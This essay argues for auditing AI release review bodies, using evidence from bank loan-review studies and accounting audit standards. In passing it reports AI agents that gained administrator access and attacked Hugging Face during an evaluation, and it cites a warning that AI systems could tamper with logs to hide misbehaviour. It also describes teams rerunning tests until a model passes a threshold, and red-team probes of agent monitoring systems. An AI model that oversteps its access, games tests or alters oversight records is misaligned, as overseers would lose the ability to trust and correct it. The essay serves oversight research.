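The bank sorted applications by a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), calculated from facts such as income and credit history, and by the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Loan officers could approve the safer combinations, but a risk manager had to approve the riskier ones. At first, only loans for more than 100% of the home's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009, the bank extended the requirement to some smaller loans with poor ratings, including loans rated 6 to 8 that were for 90% to 100% of the home's value.

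The risk managers never spoke to customers. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by email or telephone, and usually decided within a day or two. They earned a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. They also had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which was meant to keep them from refusing too many.

The risk managers' decisions depended on the evidence. One refused a couple who wanted to buy an old house but had not budgeted for repairs. Another applicant was refused after their rental income was found to appear twice in the file. A young couple on fixed-term contracts got their loan after the risk manager asked for their CVs and saw top grades and good internships.

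#### Loans on either side of the cutoff

Within two years, 3.18% of the loans that risk managers had approved were in default, compared with 2.81% of the loans that officers had approved alone. This difference doesn't show that the risk managers were ineffective, because they dealt with the riskier applications and more of their loans would probably have defaulted anyway.

Berg got around this problem by comparing loans close to the cutoff. These are the default rates for loans worth between 90% and 100% of the home's value:

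| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no risk manager) | 4.36% (no risk manager) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no risk manager) | 2.54% (risk manager required) |

Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5, as their ratings predicted. Afterwards, they defaulted less often than those rated 5. The improving economy may explain why defaults fell in both groups, but it does not easily explain why the order reversed.

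Allowing for the way defaults normally rise with worse ratings, Berg estimates that review reduced the odds of default at this cutoff by 66%. He also compared all the loans that newly needed a risk manager with all the others, before and after May 2009. The odds of default fell to 0.478 of their earlier level for the others and to about 0.198 for the newly reviewed loans:

0.198 ÷ 0.478 ≈ 0.41

By this method, review reduced the odds of default by about 59%. Because defaults are so rare, the default rate fell by almost the same percentage.

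#### Why this is better evidence than an approval rate

An approval rate of 80% does not show what would have happened without reviewers. Loans that fall just outside the cutoff for review can be used to estimate that, provided that nothing else changes at the cutoff and loan officers cannot choose which side an application falls on.

Berg confirmed with the bank's staff that they did not use the cutoffs to set prices, and he found no sudden difference in borrowers' other characteristics at the cutoffs. The second condition is less secure, because an officer could adjust the figures to avoid a review. Berg corrected for this using the figures that officers first entered. The estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but it became less precise and would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

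Responding to the paper in *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung (2014) pointed out that the bank changed its rule during a downturn, when defaults were high. He wondered whether the rule would be worth having in a boom, and how it affected the bank's earnings, growth and staff turnover. These are good reasons not to assume that every bank would benefit as much, but they don't undermine the finding that review reduced defaults at this bank.

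#### Refusals or changed terms

The risk managers could only accept or reject a loan, so they did not reduce defaults by setting new terms themselves. Refusals are the obvious explanation, but they would have had to be remarkably well aimed. Suppose a share *p* of borrowers would default without review, and that refusing 20% of applications halves the default rate among the rest. The default rate *x* among the refused borrowers must then satisfy

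0.8 × *p*/2 + 0.2 × *x* = *p*

so *x* = 3*p*. If *p* is 5%, then 15% of the refused borrowers would have defaulted, and the refused fifth of applications would have contained 60% of all the future defaults. Berg also arrives at 15%, although his own formula assumes that review eliminates a third of loans, which gives 10%.

The risk managers never met the customers, so some of the effect may have come from loan officers pre-screening applications because they expected questions, rather than from risk managers spotting bad loans. Berg suggested something like this in a 2014 talk, comparing risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint in the Catholic Church. Candidates rarely failed, he said, because the critic's presence was enough to make everyone behave properly. His study does not separate this effect from the effect of refusals.

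Even if the refusals were this accurate, 85% of the refused borrowers would have repaid. Refusing them could still make sense for a bank that earned a margin of only about 1% a year. An AI review body that stops dangerous models will probably stop some safe ones too, and each of those mistakes is a far bigger loss than one mortgage customer.

Berg thinks review worked because loan officers and risk managers had opposite incentives. He found no sign that review helped inexperienced loan officers more than experienced ones, as it should have if it worked because risk managers knew more. But every risk manager had a fixed salary, so the study cannot show whether reviewers paid by loan volume, like the loan officers, would have done as well. This matters for AI companies, whose reviewers may own shares that gain value from a launch.

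### How loan officers got past a strict cutoff

A bank could try to avoid bad judgement by using a formula to approve or reject loans. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a major European bank that did this for consumer loans. Loan officers entered the customer's details, and the computer calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected any application that missed the cutoff. Officers couldn't override the result, but they could change the details and try again. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent, not on whether customers repaid.

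On 4 May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. It narrowly failed. The officer raised the income figure by €50, which made no difference, then reduced the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan, all in 13 minutes.

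Officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications. In January 2009, the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 but left officers' sales targets unchanged. The average number of ratings per application then rose from 1.93 to 2.76 for applications that first scored 12, which had previously passed. It fell from 3.23 to 2.73 for those that first scored 15, which were now much further from passing.

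Some officers were probably correcting honest mistakes. If that were the whole explanation, loans that took many attempts should have defaulted no more often than other loans with the same final rating. At the cutoff, they defaulted considerably more often within a year:

| Period | Final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2009 | 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
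| From January 2009 | 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The first rating also predicted defaults, but the improvement from later attempts did not, which suggests that the new figures were often wrong. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the volume-based incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers who were selling too little manipulated more towards the end of the year.

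The cutoff still had some effect, since about 84% of the applications that failed at first were still failing at the last attempt. But a strict rule is only as reliable as the information it uses, and the people who supplied the information here wanted applications to pass.

Capability thresholds for AI models have the same weakness. Without inventing any numbers, a team that wants to launch can rerun a test with different prompts, settings or scoring until its model falls below the threshold, and it may have a respectable reason for each change. If a model that should fail has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test, its chance of passing at least once in four independent runs is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Lowering the threshold would not remove the temptation. When the bank changed its cutoff, its officers began reworking applications that fell just short of the new one.

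The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. Berg and colleagues could study the earlier attempts because one little-used risk management system had saved them all, and most loan officers didn't know this. An AI developer that keeps only its final test results could not detect the same behaviour.

### How information loses weight on the way up

Accurate information can also lose its influence before it reaches the decision-maker. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2009) examined the files of 424 corporate loan applicants at a multinational bank in Argentina. For each firm, a loan officer collected objective information, such as profits from audited accounts, and subjective information, such as a grade for the quality of its managers. Some applications needed only low-level approval, sometimes just the loan officer's,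 while others went to more senior people.

With two levels, the test looks like this:

log of approved credit = *a* + *bM* + (*h* + *h′M*)*H* + (*s* + *s′M*)*S* + error

Liberti and Mian compared credit decisions made by loan officers with those made by managers. They found that managers relied more on objective information from the accounts and less on the loan officer's subjective impressions.

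The firms that went to senior managers might have had more informative accounts, so Liberti and Mian adjusted for the characteristics that the bank used to assign applications and compared firms handled by the same loan officer. The pattern remained after these checks. It appeared abruptly between the second and third levels of approval, and only when the person deciding worked in a different region from the loan officer. Subjective information lost less weight when it came from an experienced officer, perhaps because managers had learned how to interpret that officer's judgement.

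*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) also found that loan officers did not report bad news about a borrower if it reflected poorly on their own ability. Their reports became more accurate when they expected a colleague to take over the borrower, since the successor would expose the problem anyway. AI testers might be similarly candid if they knew someone else would repeat their tests.

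Distant managers don't necessarily make worse decisions, because impressions can be biased and accounts are easier to check. But distance can make reviewers stricter without improving their decisions. A research brief in UCLA Anderson Review reports that remote mortgage officers rejected 5.6% of home purchase applications and local officers rejected 3.6%, yet the locally handled loans defaulted no more often.

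The same thing may happen to testers' impressions of AI models, such as the doubts some OpenAI testers had about the GPT-4o update. It would help if testers could speak directly to the person making the decision.

### What changed inside a credit committee

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a randomised trial with loan committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. The committees rarely refused anyone, because loan officers had already screened the customers and often encouraged riskier ones to ask for smaller loans. When a committee could not decide, it sent the application to a regional manager or asked the loan officer for more information.

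The bank had developed a credit score that estimated each customer's risk of default. Paravisini and Schoar randomly assigned applications to three groups. In one, the committee never saw the score. In another, it saw the score from the start. In the third, it had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that it would then see the score.

When committees saw the score, the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%. They also spent more time on each application, especially the difficult ones. Among committees that saw the score late, three quarters of the improvement came before they saw it. Expecting the score must have made these committees work harder, since it had not yet given them any new information. They may have worried about looking like poor judges, though the trial did not test this.

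Branches that used the scores approved about as many loans as similar branches that did not, but fewer of their borrowers defaulted. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised part of the study. If it is right, the committees made better decisions while approving about the same number of loans, so counting approvals would not have revealed the improvement. An AI company could run a similar study by asking its reviewers for a provisional verdict before they see an outside tester's results.

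### Where the comparison with AI releases fails

Berg could detect the effect of review because the bank had thousands of loans and a few percent of them defaulted. AI companies release few major models, and the harms they fear most should be very rare. Suppose severe harm followed 1% of releases without review and 0.5% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher would need about

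(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

releases in each group. No developer will ever have that many, and nobody should want to skip thousands of reviews to find out.

Researchers could instead study more common failures, such as jailbreaks discovered after launch or updates that companies have to withdraw. Routine product review may be the best place to try this because it has many more cases. If Microsoft gave each product a risk score and sent those above a cutoff to specialists, it could compare later incidents on either side of the cutoff. A good result would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that the same company can stop a dangerous frontier model.

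Defaults are also easier to interpret than AI harms. The bank counted a borrower as in default after 90 days of missed payments, or earlier if repayment seemed unlikely. But if someone uses a model to help plan an attack, the developer may never learn about it, and investigators may disagree about how much the model contributed.

A bank also has a stronger reason than an AI company to want its reviewers to succeed. The mortgage bank kept its loans instead of selling them to investors, so it lost money when borrowers defaulted. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that released it. The risk managers in Berg's study also had the final say on the loans they reviewed, unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

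## Judging a review body from its own records

Researchers could measure what loan reviewers achieved because the banks kept detailed files on loan applications. No AI developer has published comparable files on its releases. An auditor with access to such files could check whether the reviewers examined the evidence, changed any release plans and made sure the changes happened.

### Why a signature is not enough

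Larger US public companies must have outside auditors examine their internal controls, the checks that keep errors out of their accounts. One common type is the management review control, in which a manager looks over figures that someone else has prepared and asks about anything unexpected. An AI release review works in much the same way.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, found that many of them tested such controls badly. A manager can sign a page without reading it, and the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) advises that confirming that a review was signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective.

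The guidance treats a control's design and its operation as separate questions. A review is well designed if it would catch a serious error when people carry it out as written. That depends on whether the reviewer has enough skill and authority, sees detailed enough figures and investigates small enough discrepancies. The auditor checks how the review operates by picking particular occasions and examining what the reviewer did.

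PCAOB staff give the example of a company with four branches. Each month, each branch's financial controller compares its expenses with the forecast and the previous year's figures, investigates any large differences and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats the comparison using the controller's information to see whether the same differences stand out. The auditor also observes some of the discussions or reads summaries of them, and checks whether anyone corrected the accounts.

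An auditor could do the same with a release review by reading the test reports that the reviewers received, listing the serious problems and checking the minutes for each one. If the reviewers never discussed one of those problems, the company should be able to explain why.

PCAOB staff warn auditors not to conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a launch without a scandal is weak evidence of a good review, because the model might have been safe without the review.

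The comparison with accounting is limited because competent people can disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor should therefore ask whether the reviewers' reasons fit the evidence, even if the auditor would have decided differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar task called a confirmatory assessment, which examines how a developer assessed its own model and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions.

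Auditors can also do their job badly. In 46 of the 309 audits (15%) covered by a PCAOB report on its 2010 inspections, the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Those firms had a detailed written standard to follow, while AI auditors have no agreed standard yet, so a favourable report from an AI auditor would also need careful reading.

### The files an auditor needs

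The auditor should begin by listing every release that anyone at the company proposed during the period. The review body's agenda is a poor source for this list because it may omit models that teams withdrew after an informal warning. Launch calendars, product plans and promises to customers would show what the company intended to release, and the logs of the systems that run its models would show what it did release. PCAOB inspectors criticised auditors who relied on a company's computer-generated reports without testing whether they were complete. The auditor should likewise test whether any list of releases supplied by the developer is complete.

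The auditor can then look for a sign-off record for every model that customers can use, which would expose releases that skipped the review. Tracing every planned release to its outcome would expose models that teams withdrew or quietly dropped. For each proposal, the auditor needs these records:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| First dated release plan | What the company intended before the review |
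| All versions of the test reports, including failed runs | Whether the team repeated tests until the model passed |
| Reviewers' questions and the team's replies | Whether the reviewers influenced the plan before the meeting |
| Minutes and written objections | What the reviewers discussed and who disagreed |
| Decision, conditions and the person responsible for each | What had to happen before release |
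| Release logs and the released model's settings | Whether it happened, and when |

Zico Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial shows why a review body's questions matter as well as its decisions. Kolter, who had declined to discuss the subject in 2025, testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, according to Not For Private Gain. He said that many other requests for information or data had also ended up delaying a model. A list of the committee's formal decisions would leave out those other delays.

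This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but it comes from the committee's chair. The public does not know which models he meant, when the delays happened or why. The committee's files would show whether each request for a delay followed a finding and changed a planned release date. Not For Private Gain notes that the members are part-time, with no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

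### Who can see the files in late 2026

#### Evaluators at Anthropic

Six employees of METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, now work at Anthropic as embedded evaluators. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in what they publish but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction.

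This access probably covers most of a release file. Anthropic said in a post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that embedded evaluators could follow its decisions on how it builds and deploys models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. The exception for privileged information could still be a serious gap. If lawyers advise on the risks during a release meeting, the company may be able to withhold that part of the discussion, including any objections, from the evaluators.

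METR has seen unpublished reviews at Anthropic before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of the next risk report. It has not yet published a review of how Anthropic decided on a particular launch.

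Anthropic's other evaluators have had less access. Reuters reported in October that the non-profit SecureBio was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish. Johnson wrote in late November that SecureBio and Accenture also had "employee-like access". Anthropic may have widened their terms since October, or Johnson may have overlooked the differences.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic chose its evaluators and let them in voluntarily. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei has called for a law requiring frontier AI companies to give independent evaluators this kind of access.

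#### Evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but gave them narrower tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings during training. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

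A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closest to an audit of release decisions. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect those decisions, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi). Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices but points out that none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

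OpenAI also limits which of its employees the evaluators may speak to. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts it without OpenAI's approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI staff used a Slack channel to discuss their concern that GPT-4o was sycophantic, so evaluators working under these terms could have missed it.

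Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's claim that reviewers ignored a warning would be hard to verify without internal messages. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information simply because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

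OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot project, but the current terms are inadequate for auditing a review body because the company under examination chooses most of the employees evaluators interview.

#### Auditors under Illinois law

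From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A developer that qualifies later will have 90 days to begin. The law, SB 315, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

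Whether an auditor could demand the minutes of a release meeting depends on what "reasonably necessary" means. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires a published safety framework covering internal governance, among other subjects. If that framework describes who approves releases and how, the company would struggle to justify withholding the minutes. A vaguer framework would give the auditor less to check.

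A review body could also hold every required meeting and still be a rubber stamp that approves every model. The law firm Cooley (2026) expects the Illinois law to make companies show that their processes work as intended. For companies to show this about release reviews, auditors would have to test individual decisions, as PCAOB staff recommend for accounts.

The state may see little of what the auditors find. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted audit report. Developers must keep each report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years.

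#### Regulators in California, New York and the EU

Illinois copied much of its law from California and New York but added the audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman finds that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Their regulators therefore depend mainly on what developers publish and report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. California may learn more from that lawsuit because courts can order a company to produce documents.

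The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission broader powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to assess compliance, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model. A request could cover release files if they were relevant to a duty under the Act, but the Commission has to ask for them.

#### Enough time to read them

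Access to records is of little use to an auditor who doesn't have time to read them. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

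Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review its latest risk report, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model could be very useful for finding messages that contradict the minutes. But a person should read what it finds, and an auditor should be wary of relying on a model made by the company under review.

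### An invented audit of 40 decisions

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company's review body made 40 release decisions over two years. It approved 31 proposals unchanged and seven with conditions, delayed two and refused none. The company had rated ten of the proposals as high-risk before the review.

| Decision | High-risk files | Low-risk files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
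| Approved unchanged | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Approved with conditions or delayed | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The review body changed nine of the 40 proposals, or 22.5%. The lack of refusals is less informative. Using the same method as for the 20 approvals discussed earlier, the highest refusal rate that fits the record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

A body that refuses one proposal in 14 could therefore have produced this record. For the ten high-risk files alone, the upper bound on the refusal rate is about 26%, so the record provides very little evidence about how willing the body is to refuse a dangerous model.

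The changes are more informative, because they affected 60% of the high-risk files and only 10% of the low-risk ones. If the body had chosen nine files to change at random, the chance of at least six being high-risk would have been about 0.3%, so its decisions were evidently related to risk.

But the reviewers might have looked only at the risk rating, adding a condition to most high-risk proposals without opening the test reports. The auditor should compare the test results of the six high-risk proposals that the body changed with those of the four it approved unchanged. If the four had clearly better results, the reviewers probably used those results. The auditor should also re-rate some of the low-risk proposals, in case product teams chose that rating to get an easier review.

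Some of the changes may also have been in the release plan already. If four of the six high-risk changes were, the body would have changed only two of ten high-risk files and three of 30 low-risk ones. Five changes made at random would include at least two high-risk files about 37% of the time, so the apparent connection with risk could easily be chance. The auditor therefore has to read all nine changed files before drawing a conclusion from the percentages.

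The seven conditional approvals contained 12 conditions. The company verified five of these (42%) before release and four afterwards, and never verified the other three. Customers therefore received the model before anyone had confirmed that seven of the required safeguards or limits were in place. How serious this was depends on what those seven were, since checking a misuse classifier late is much worse than checking the wording of a user guide late.

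The files also contain three objections, and the company answered one of them. The other two are evidence of a problem, because nothing in the files shows that anyone considered them.

Suppose the auditor finds from the files that the nine changes were real and that the test results explain the difference between the high-risk files. The auditor could then reasonably conclude that the body is not a rubber stamp, but that the company does not reliably carry out the body's decisions. The record is too short to show whether the body would refuse a release. The company should block each launch until a named person has verified its conditions, and answer the two outstanding objections in writing.

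### How a company could stage the record

#### Trivial conditions

A company that knows what auditors count can improve its figures without improving its review. The easiest way is to add conditions that no team could fail, such as finishing the system card before launch. If the invented company had added one such condition to each of its 31 unchanged approvals and verified them all before release, it would have changed 100% of its proposals instead of 22.5%. The share of conditions verified before release would have risen from 42% to 84% (36 of 43).

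To find out whether a review's conditions changed a release, the auditor should compare each condition with the first release plan and leave out any that the team already intended to meet. The auditor should also ask the engineers what they did differently because of each remaining condition. If they can't think of anything, the condition probably had no effect.

#### Scripted dissent

A committee's chair could stage an objection by asking a colleague to raise a mild concern to which the product team already has a good answer. The minutes would then record an objection, a reply and a unanimous decision. A prepared reply does not prove that the objection was staged, because a competent team anticipates questions. An auditor should be more suspicious if the same person always objects, or if the objections never concern the worst test results.

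Private interviews are the best check on the records. The auditor can ask the objector whether anyone suggested the question to them, what answer they would have rejected and whether they had other concerns that the minutes omit. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters. If the company chooses the interviewees, it can pick people who will support the official account.

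#### Minutes written afterwards

Most minutes are finished after the meeting, so a delay of a day or two is normal. Minutes first written after an accident, or after the auditor announced a visit, deserve much less trust. A document's version history shows when people created and edited it, and the auditor can compare these times with calendars, messages and the time customers first got access to the model. Mistakes in the text can also show that minutes were written later than claimed, such as when the minutes of a Monday meeting mention a test that finished the following Thursday.

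Employees may be able to change dates in their company's systems. To guard against this, the company could send an outsider a hash of the minutes on the day of the meeting. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small edit to the file changes the code. The outsider could later detect changes without having read the original minutes.

AI models might also tamper with the evidence. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's internal systems, according to Not For Private Gain. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and recommended that the tools that record it should be treated as critical to security. An auditor should therefore prefer logs that the model under review could not have altered.

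Entries that embarrass the company are more believable, because a company inventing a flattering record would be unlikely to include them. OpenAI has disclosed that its staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. That entry concerned a test, not a launch.

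#### Planted errors

A review body can keep honest minutes and still miss a dangerous fault. An auditor could test whether reviewers notice faults by planting errors, much as GAO tested ethics boards with a fake medical device. Employees would probably realise that an invented frontier model was fake, so the auditor could alter a copy of a real test report, for example by removing an important result. A senior official outside the review body would have to know about the test and make sure nobody released a model because of the altered report.

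Even three planted errors could help show how careful reviewers are. Careful reviewers with an 80% chance of noticing each error would miss all three only 0.8% of the time, while careless reviewers with a 20% chance would miss all three about 51% of the time. Missing all three is therefore 64 times as likely if the reviewers are careless. Catching at least one would be much weaker evidence of careful review, because careless reviewers would do so about half the time.

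Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted similar tests of other controls. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses.

#### Conditions in the released product

An auditor should also use the released model as a customer would and try to do what each condition is supposed to prevent. They should repeat this for different groups of users, because a company may turn off a safeguard for some of them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its filters, so the number alone does not prove that it broke a condition. An auditor would need to find out whether anyone had approved an exemption for the contractors before the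 chats began.

The auditor should retest the conditions later, because the company can change a model's safeguards after launch. PCAOB inspectors criticised an audit team that had tested some highly subjective controls three to six months before the end of the year, then asked only general questions about whether anything had changed.
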